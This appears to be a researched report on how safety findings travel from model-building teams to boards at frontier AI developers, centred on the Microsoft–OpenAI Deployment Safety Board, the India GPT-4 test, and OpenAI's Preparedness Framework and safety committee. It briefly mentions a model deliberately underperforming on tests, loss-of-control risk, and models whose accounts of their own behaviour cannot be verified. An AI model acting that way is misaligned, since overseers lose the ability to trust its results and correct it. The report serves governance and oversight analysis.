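# How safety findings from several model-building teams reach the board at frontier AI developers

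## How a safety finding reaches a board, and why several teams make it harder

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Sometimes a test result, an incident, a near miss or a worried employee gives reason to think that a model or a weakness in its safeguards could cause severe harm. Usually only a few engineers know about such a safety-relevant finding at first. Executives and, above them, the board of directors have the authority to delay an expensive product, but the board is several layers away from those engineers. Some developers also train or substantially modify models in more than one team, division or subsidiary. Each of these model-building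 units has its own tests, managers and deadlines, and each may know something that the other units and the directors do not.

### The board and its committees

A company's managers, led by the chief executive, run it day to day. The board of directors oversees them, chooses and can replace the chief executive, and guides the company's strategy. Under the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, the board also sets the company's risk appetite, meaning the types and amount of risk the company may take to pursue its goals. Some countries split the board's work between a supervisory board of outsiders and a management board of executives. American companies have a single board that can include both executives and outside directors.

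Outside directors usually have less access to information than senior managers, so they know mostly what managers send them. But under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors have a duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to have a reporting system and to respond to its warnings.

Boards assign detailed subjects, such as audit or safety, to smaller committees of directors. Under the OECD's principles, these committees monitor and advise, while the whole board stays responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. The whole board therefore needs a reliable way to learn what its committees know, because a finding that has reached the safety committee may not have reached the other directors. A body can also be called a board without being the company's board of directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,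 Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the members of the "Frontier AI Governance Board" at the Emirati company G42 as the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. These are managers, so a finding reported to them has not yet reached the directors.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities, the thresholds for them and the safeguards each threshold requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. Nine include conditions for holding back a release, and eight include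 conditions for halting development. All twelve include a commitment to some form of accountability.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a complete framework would work. The company first sets a risk tolerance, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then picks measurable proxies. The key risk indicator might be the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the key control indicator might be the share of attacks that the safeguards block. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. Any two of these values (tolerance, risk threshold, control threshold) determine the third. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called residual risk, and a board would want to compare it with its risk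 appetite.

The same framework has a governance part that covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Researchers have given this part less attention than one might expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) catalogues unsolved problems at every stage from planning to mitigation, but leaves out reporting and governance to keep its scope manageable. Much of the detailed guidance on what boards should hear comes from older industries, especially banking.

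### Trigger, owner and route

Any process for reporting safety findings to the board has to specify what triggers a report, who is responsible for the risk in each unit, and which route the report takes.

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to report a finding to a higher level. Without one, reporting depends on whether someone is brave enough to speak up. In Amazon's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, the trigger is an evaluation result above a critical capability threshold. This trigger is clear, but it does not cover an engineer's suspicion that a model underperformed on purpose, or a near miss. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to compliance with the European Union's AI Act, describes a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

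The risk owner is the named person who answers for managing a given risk in a given unit. Under the European code, ownership starts with executives who run research or product development and passes down to the managers of particular research domains or products. A different executive, with no such business to run, supports and monitors their risk work. The separation matters because the owner of a risk is often the person with a launch date to meet. (A fuller version is the three lines model, which separates those who take risks from those who monitor them and from those who check both independently.)

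The escalation route is the sequence of people and bodies that carry the finding to the board. At Amazon, evaluators report to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Sensibly, two of the three are outside the team whose model crossed the threshold, but the rule leaves open whether any board member learns of the finding.

### Informing, approving and stopping

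Directors' powers can differ widely once a finding reaches them. Stelling and colleagues describe three arrangements, all from frameworks in force in 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether safeguards were adequate, and shared the decision and the underlying reports with the board. The directors approved changes to the policy, but the company only informed them of decisions about individual models. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. OpenAI let a board committee see the process, and the board could reverse a decision that management had already made.

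If the directors do nothing, a release goes ahead when management only has to inform them, but waits when management needs their approval. If they have the power to reverse a release, it goes ahead unless they act in time, so that power is only as useful as findings are quick to reach them. A board that learns of a finding a month after launch can withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall one whose parameters the public has already downloaded. Even when their approval is required, directors who see only management's summary may sign whatever it recommends.

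### What several units add

Units may rate risk on different scales. In the versions METR compared, Microsoft would rate a model "critical" if it substantially lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known biological weapon. OpenAI reserved "critical" for models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention. Two units of one company, say a long-standing research laboratory and a newly acquired start-up, could differ just as much, and directors who received "high" from one and "critical" from the other would have no way to rank them.

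Units may also share a base model that one unit trains and the others adapt for their own products. A weakness that one unit finds in its version may then exist in all of them, so the finding has to reach the other units as well as the board. For risk assessment, the AI Office treats all the versions that together create the danger as a single model. These include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. If each unit tests only its own version, nobody in the company assesses that combined model.

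When one unit modifies another's model, it can become unclear who is responsible for a safety finding. Suppose a research laboratory trains a model, tests it and finds the safeguards adequate. A product division then trains it further to carry out long tasks, and the model stops refusing some requests it used to refuse. The laboratory tested the model before this change, and the division tested only what it meant to change. For separate companies, the European code partly addresses this by limiting documentation duties. If a company that modifies a model legally counts as the provider of the modified version, it should have to document only the modification. No such default applies within one company unless someone writes it down. Even that rule would fit this case badly, because the danger comes from the combination of the original model and the further training.

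Some risks arise from the combined work of several units, and no single unit sees the whole risk. For example, one unit's model may be good at finding flaws in software while another unit builds the tools that let models work unattended for days, and neither crosses a threshold alone. The OECD advises company groups with large or complex risks to consider direct reporting to the board on group-wide risk. It also says that directors of a listed parent company should have access to key information about its subsidiaries.

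### Two worked examples

Both of these are illustrative arithmetic, with invented inputs.

Take a company with five units, each of which carries a 0.8% chance per year of a severe incident, independently of the others. A unit must report to the board if its own risk exceeds 1%. The board has set a limit of 2% for the company as a whole. The chance that at least one unit has a severe incident in the year is

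1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵ ≈ 0.039, or about 3.9%.

That is nearly twice the company's limit, yet no unit makes a report and none has broken a rule. Even three such units would together exceed the 2% limit. To keep five units within it, the company would have to hold each one to about 0.4% or assign someone to add up the risks.

Banks do give someone that job. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, issued in 2021 for the largest American banking groups, defines risk appetite as an aggregate. Under the guidance, an independent risk function sets limits for the whole firm and at finer levels. Good records alone would not be enough. Campos and colleagues recommend a central risk register and suggest that it show, for each risk, the level for the company's riskiest model. In the five-unit company the entry would be 0.8%, even though they define risk tolerance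 as an aggregate.

Units that share a base model probably don't fail independently. If the only possible failure is a shared flaw that causes an incident in all five units at once, the chance of a bad year falls back to 0.8%, but a bad year brings five incidents. The expected number of incidents is 0.04 a year whether the units fail independently or together. If half of each unit's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own work, the chance of at least one incident is about 2.4%, still over the limit. Correlation can therefore bring a company under a limit on how often incidents happen while making the worst year much worse.

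No developer can yet measure its yearly risk to a tenth of a percentage point, and Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep risk within a tolerance. Most frameworks describe levels of capability in words. If anything, that makes the problem harder, because five ratings of "medium" can't be added up, and someone has to judge what they amount to together.

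The second example concerns the route. At each level of management, Campos and colleagues observe, people have reasons to pass on good news, and the bad news drops out until senior management receives only a small fraction of what it needs. Suppose a finding has to pass four managers, each of whom forwards it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. None of them is especially negligent. The finding reaches the board with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. Now add a second, independent route that works half the time, perhaps an internal auditor who reports to the audit committee. The finding is lost only if both routes fail:

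1 − (0.59 × 0.5) ≈ 0.70, or about 70%.

If all four managers were replaced with better ones, who each forward a finding nine times in ten, it would have a 66% chance of reaching the board. Cutting the chain to two managers instead would give it a 64% chance. Adding a mediocre second route would raise the chance slightly above either figure.

Correlation among the four managers' judgments makes a finding more likely to reach the board. If whatever convinces the first manager also convinces the rest, the finding arrives 80% of the time. Correlation between the two routes makes arrival less likely. If both routes depend on the same incident log, or on the goodwill of the same executive, they will tend to lose the same findings, and in the worst case the second route raises the total only to 50%. The findings that both routes lose are presumably the unwelcome ones.

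### The cost of telling the board everything

If a company tried to avoid these losses by sending the board every finding from every unit, the directors would have no practical way to tell which ones matter. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) reported, after a multi-year review, that bank boards could be "overwhelmed by the quantity and complexity of information they receive". Supervisors had added to the load with more than 170 expectations of boards, spread over 27 letters. The Federal Reserve proposed to send most of the problems that bank examiners find to senior management, and to involve the board only when a problem concerned the board's own governance duties or when management had failed to fix it.

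That rule works less well for a dangerous model than for faults that can wait for a second look, because the model may already be public by the time management has visibly failed. Lowering the threshold for reporting would not solve the problem either. If the five-unit company lowered its reporting limit to 0.4%, all five units would report, and the directors would receive five separate papers, each giving a risk of 0.8%, which is not very alarming on its own. Someone would still have to combine the papers before the meeting.

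So somebody has to sort the findings, and if only managers do it, information will again be lost on its way up the chain. The 2021 guidance leaves the first sorting to management but gives directors a part in it. They tell senior management what information they need and complain if its volume, structure or quality is wrong. They also make their own inquiries between meetings, including among staff who do not report directly to the chief executive.

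## Microsoft and OpenAI: a joint safety board and what directors were not told

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and uses OpenAI's models in its own products, including the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistants. Reporting safety findings from several units was an unusual problem here because the units belonged to two companies, each with its own managers and board of directors. OpenAI trained the models, and Microsoft could release them to the public.

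### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed frontier models through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them, and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. The review had to come before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a further product. Reviewers tried to discover what the model could do, drawing on OpenAI's experience of releasing models and on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for AI. Several frontier models went through the process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

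On paper this was a good trigger for review because it covered downstream deployment, so a Microsoft product team could not skip the review by saying that the model was OpenAI's responsibility. But despite its name, the panel was not a board of directors, and someone still had to tell each company's directors what it had decided. OpenAI's directors, who ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, depended largely on Sam Altman, the chief executive, to tell them what the panel had approved and whether anyone had bypassed it.

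### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot on Bing users in India. Few people noticed until February 2023, when the company launched the bot publicly and it behaved erratically in long conversations. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* then reported that public testing had been under way since November and had already shown similar problems. Semafor reported the early testers' complaints alongside an assurance from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release. Smith may well have been right about the February launch, but a thorough review before February would not have covered the people who used the bot in November.

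OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company then reversed itself and confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

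An April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. It reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. This differs from Microsoft's version, and the difference affects whether a clearer rule would have helped. If nobody at Microsoft thought a small trial needed a review, the rule for triggering one was badly written or badly understood, and clarifying it might have fixed the problem. If Microsoft knew of its partner's objection and proceeded, the joint board lacked the authority to stop one of its own two members, which a clearer rule would have done little to change.

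Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave sworn testimony on the episode in the spring of 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes the trial, which opened in a federal court in Oakland in April. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

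The India test seems to have been a failure of process with a fairly harmless model, closer to a near miss than to a disaster. Directors would want to know about a near miss because they can learn from it whether a control works before they need it.

### How OpenAI's directors found out

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, tells the directors' side in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. She writes that an OpenAI employee stopped one of the independent directors on the way out of a long board meeting and asked about the breach. Altman and Brockman had both been in the meeting, and neither had mentioned the breach. OpenAI's lead counsel has disputed the allegations. If Hagey's account is right, the board learned of the breach informally from an employee after the formal route, through the chief executive, had failed.

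Hagey also reports that in the same winter Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the documentation and found approval for only one of them. The discrepancy could be a lapse of memory, and the account comes largely from the side that later dismissed Altman. Still, Toner could check the claim only because the joint board's decisions were in writing.

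Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly judge how well those processes worked.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and Larry Summers, then a fellow director, replied in The Economist that month. They wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project and ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI had suddenly released a dangerous new model, but a weaker one to Toner's complaint about what the board knew. An old model in a new product can reach far more people and be used in ways that nobody tested, and the directors could not have asked about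 either if they did not know that the product was coming.

The trial added deposition testimony from Tasha McCauley, another director at the time. She said Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. At least one press account places the GPT-4 Turbo launch in India, but it probably combines two separate episodes, since OpenAI did not announce that model until November 2023, a year after the Bing test.

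According to CryptoRank's summary of McCauley's evidence, Altman falsely told one director that McCauley wanted to remove Toner from the board. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's safety policies. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that McCauley also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit business, at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher".

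The witnesses spoke under oath, unlike most sources of public information about AI companies. But McCauley and Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and had a decision to defend, and Musk's lawyers used their evidence to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios notes. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own company, xAI, but this has no bearing on what happened in India. Microsoft admitted that the test there went ahead without prior review, so that central fact doesn't depend on any of these witnesses. What Altman told his directors, and whether he meant to mislead them, is much less certain.

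### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that employees then revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned within four days, while most of the directors who had removed him left.

The TechCrunch article, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, lists the India deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also objected to Altman's conflict-averse style of management. An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, completed in March 2024, found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the board's decision. OpenAI has since cited this finding when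 former directors criticise the company.

The two accounts are more compatible than either side tends to admit. A director could think the Bing trial harmless and still be alarmed to learn of it from an employee in a hallway. If safety findings reach the board mainly through the chief executive, directors who stop trusting him can no longer rely on the findings they receive. But the review does rule out a popular version of the story, in which the directors had discovered a dangerous model and acted to stop it.

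The episode also shows how blunt the directors' powers were in practice. The board took the largest step a board can take, replacing the chief executive, but the change lasted less than a week. A narrower power, such as holding back one release until the paperwork arrived, would have suited a dispute over missing approvals much better. OpenAI has since given a board committee explicit authority to halt a release.

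### The models Microsoft builds itself

In the events of 2022, Microsoft was a customer with an early copy of another company's model. It now also trains its own models, in more than one part of the company. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that went from a private preview with selected customers to a public preview in August 2026. A division called Microsoft AI developed two image generators in the same family. Microsoft Research published Fara-7B, a small, freely downloadable model that operates a computer for the user. Microsoft also has the Phi series of smaller language models, and other teams adapt models for individual customers.

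These units share some testing and do some separately. A central AI Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. But after launching its first image model, the Microsoft AI team built its own safety evaluation platform and used it on the second. Microsoft presents the platform as a complement to central testing, and a team that knows its product will often write better tests for it. But the results may start out in a system that one unit designed for itself. Microsoft says it is still developing the internal tools that let product, governance and leadership teams follow risks across the company.

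### What sets off a review, and who decides

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), a revision of a 2025 policy, sets the rules for the most capable models. It tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for the last two and says it is still researching how to test for them.

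Microsoft first runs a less intensive screening, using benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, on any model that falls under the frontier rules of the European Union, California or New York. It screens the model during and after the main phase of training, after the further training that follows, before deployment, and at least every six months from then on. A model that shows frontier abilities gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out its full capability, for instance by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. They rate it low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability.

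A high or critical rating blocks deployment until safeguards bring the model back to medium or below. If Microsoft can't achieve that, the framework commits it to pausing both development and deployment. This rule suits weapons risks better than autonomy risks. A model can refuse to discuss nerve agents and still be a good product. But the high rating for autonomy starts when a model can do several days' worth of general human work. Customers buy AI agents for that ability, so it isn't obvious which safeguard would lower the rating without removing it.

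The results then go to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, with a recommendation on deployment. The recommendation must include arguments that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's added benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that it can be deployed securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. The framework doesn't name the officers. The most likely candidates are Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, because they lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly and oversees the programme at executive level.

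Weighing a model's benefits against its residual risk is a decision about risk appetite, which belongs to the board under the OECD's principles. Yet Microsoft's framework does not tie the officers' judgment to any limit set by the directors. The officers can also delegate, so someone below them could in principle approve the release of a model initially rated "critical". The framework sets no rating at which anyone must inform a director, and no deadline for doing so. It states only that Microsoft's wider corporate governance applies, including internal audit and board oversight.

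Microsoft staff can report concerns about the framework anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also updated its whistleblower policy over the past year to cover concerns about AI. Given how news of the India test reached OpenAI's directors, this reporting route may be one of the more useful provisions.

### Models from OpenAI and other suppliers

Microsoft's products still run on other companies' models as well as its own, and the framework covers those outside models only partly. A supplier's model needs the frontier screening if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

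Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and Microsoft uses 6 × 10²⁴ to adapt it. That is a fifth of the original, so this rule requires no screening. If the supplier had kept its figure secret, the default limit would apply, and the same work would be well over it. Computing power is also a rough guide to danger, since a short round of fine-tuning that uses little computing power can remove a model's refusals. The framework does call for a new deep assessment after significant fine-tuning, but only for models that have already had one.

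A supplier's model that Microsoft uses unchanged does not meet the fine-tuning test, so it comes under the company's general AI programme, which reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. A separate team examined more than 450 "sensitive uses", cases where an AI system could, for example, injure someone or affect their legal status. Its reviews included Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Microsoft's rulebook also has a new chapter on AI applications that it buys. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* page, the process starts with the provider's documentation, and then staff review the risks of the particular use.

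So if the Bing team wanted to try an unreleased OpenAI model on users in one country today, the frontier framework would probably not prevent it. The general programme might, but only if the team treated a limited trial as a release. The framework does not mention the joint Deployment Safety Board, so a reader cannot tell from it whether that board would have a say.

When Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations in November, it said that existing controls can observe activity around models but cannot independently verify the models' accounts of their own behaviour. It plans to build the resulting standards into its own AI division, its developer platform and Copilot. The standards would mainly help customers and security teams. Directors would benefit only if someone turned the evidence into a report for them.

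### Which directors oversee AI

That report would go first to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Under its charter, which Microsoft quotes on its corporate responsibility pages, the committee helps the board oversee "policies and programs and related risks" in fields that include responsible AI, environmental sustainability, privacy, digital safety, competition, trade and national security. Microsoft's managers for responsible AI meet the committee regularly. According to the Microsoft transparency report, these meetings give the committee "visibility into progress" and contribute to wider discussions of strategy and risk.

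A committee that reviews progress can usefully notice, for instance, that the number of agent reviews has doubled while the team has not grown. Receiving an urgent finding about one model between meetings is a different job. Microsoft's managers decide on individual models, as Anthropic's did in 2025, but Microsoft's framework does not commit the company to sharing those decisions with the board.

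Internal audit offers a second route, usually through a board's audit committee. Hugh Johnston, who chairs Microsoft's audit committee, will not stand for re-election in December, according to the October proxy statement cited in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, is leaving Microsoft's board at the same time. Hoffman also sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023, so he was a director of both companies when the Bing test took place in India.

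## OpenAI: an advisory group, the chief executive and a board committee

OpenAI has published more than Microsoft about who handles a safety finding inside the company. Most of the rules are in its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2023) introduced a beta version in December 2023, a month after the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned, and revised it in April 2025. OpenAI uses the framework to track three model abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

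### From a test score to the advisory group

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. It sets a score for each test in advance, called an "indicative threshold", and a model that reaches it may have High or Critical capability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

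Some of these threshold scores are easier to justify than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures that biologists wrote from their own experience. The threshold is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in a group of 12, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. For Critical biological ability, there is no obvious human group to compare a model with. In one test at that level, the model predicts how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein. OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and says it was difficult to set, so a future score of 0.58 should probably worry the advisory group about as much as one of 0.62.

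The group doesn't have to follow the scores. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts or an outside laboratory. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The framework always covers new frontier models for release and agents for internal use that substantially advance the frontier. An existing model needs a new review if its conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer apply. Such a rule could have applied to ChatGPT in 2022, when OpenAI put an older model into a new product.

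The rule for modified models is looser. If a team distils or fine-tunes a model that stayed below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless someone has reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This avoids a lot of pointless testing, but a report may then depend on whether the team that changed the model notices an increase it wasn't looking for.

When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguards work and assess the residual risk. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

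### Who decides, and what goes on file

Under Appendix B of the framework, the recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates. This person makes the final decision on deployment and accepts any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

Leadership can also decide without the group. Under Appendix B, the group has no power to "filibuster". This is sensible, because a panel that could block a release by never finishing its review would have an unintended veto. But the clause is not limited to delays, so it would also let an impatient chief executive go ahead without any recommendation, and the framework doesn't require him to tell the directors that he has done so.

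OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. For major deployments, the company also promises to publish its own reasoning. It does not specifically promise to record the chief executive's reasons if he overrules the group, and a public explanation of a launch need not mention that the group opposed it. A director would want a record of any recommendation that management rejected, like the written approvals Helen Toner asked for in winter 2022.

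Any staff member can report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating such reports. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, "we" can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. OpenAI doesn't specify who "we" are, how many hours the group has, or whether anyone should call a director. The 2025 revision also gave lower priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous attacks on the company's own safeguards. Those attacks are a good way to test a filter, but they don't test whether staff can reach the advisory group's chair in an emergency or know who the deputy is.

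The last stage is the board's Safety and Security Committee. It receives "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. The board may then reverse a decision or order a different course. But no rating, not even Critical, obliges anyone to notify the committee, so the directors may not know when to use these powers.

### How the committee lost its chief executive

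OpenAI created the committee on 28 May 2024. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024) lists its leaders as directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, along with Altman. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of security Matt Knight were also members, according to Carrier Management (2024). The committee had 90 days to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safety practices, and would then make recommendations to the full board.

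Several of the committee's members ran the practices it was reviewing. That probably helped the committee write recommendations that engineers could carry out. But it would have been a poor place to take a complaint about any of those managers, and after the events of 2022 and 2023, a complaint about the chief executive was plausible.

The arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee, which gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In February 2025 OpenAI's report on its voluntary safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025) already described the present sequence, in which the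 advisory group makes recommendations to leadership and the committee oversees major releases.

In October 2025, OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in the state, signed a memorandum of understanding that backs the safety committee's powers. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation. Under the memorandum, the committee stays with the foundation. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business, although he can attend the business board's meetings and see the safety information it receives. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

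The newest member is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on 9 September that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI probably wouldn't have chosen him if it wanted a quiet committee. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

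### The power to halt a release

The memorandum addresses a weakness of policies built on thresholds. A model can pass every test a company has and still worry an experienced director, perhaps about something nobody knows how to test. If the directors could act only when a model failed the company's rules, they would have to show that someone had applied the rules wrongly. The committee can instead halt a release because it finds the evidence unconvincing.

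This still differs from the arrangement at Naver, where the directors must approve every release. At OpenAI, a release can go ahead without any action by the committee, whether its members are satisfied, divided or unaware that a decision is due.

If OpenAI's part-time directors had to approve every release, they might soon do so without much thought, because the company releases models often. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month.

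Suppose management is about to release a model that the committee ought to stop. The probabilities in this example are invented. If the committee has the power to halt releases, it has a 70% chance of learning of the problem in time and, if it does, an 80% chance of stopping the release, which makes the overall chance 56%. If the committee must approve every release, it always sees the file, but it has dozens of others to read and spots the problem only 60% of the time. On these numbers the two systems are almost equally good. If the committee keeps the power to halt and managers must also notify it before releasing any model rated High or Critical, it nearly always learns in time and has few enough files to read them properly, so the chance rises to nearly 80%. OpenAI could add a rule like this without giving the directors any new power.

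### Objections to the arrangement

Critics object that the chief executive, who answers for revenue and launch dates, accepts the residual risk first, and the directors review that decision afterwards, when customers may already be waiting. A defender can reply that a committee of outsiders can't run a laboratory. Some decisions about a dangerous model have to be made the same evening, and the board can still reverse them.

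The reply is convincing for decisions to stop, because managers should be able to shut something down without asking anyone. It is much less convincing for decisions to go ahead, where waiting three days for a director's answer costs the company some sales but rarely makes anyone less safe. OpenAI's framework treats both kinds of decision the same way.

Another objection is that nearly all of the foundation's directors, who are supposed to supervise the business, also sat on its board when the new structure took effect. The Verge Today's *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*, a repost of a 2024 article from The Verge, made a similar point about the committee by comparing it with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's content decisions and has no Meta directors among its members.

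There are also decent replies to the concern about overlapping boards. Directors who sit on both boards know the business, so news that reaches one board has also reached the other. Kolter does not sit on the business board. The restructuring terms also require directors of the business to set aside shareholders' financial interests when they deal with safety and security. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well that rule works, since a director who has spent a year approving a model's budget may sincerely believe the model is safe enough. The overlap helps information travel but probably makes a refusal less likely. Refusal is the committee's main power, so more members without a seat on the business board would be useful. Christiano describes his seat as one on the nonprofit board.

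### The Frontier Governance Framework

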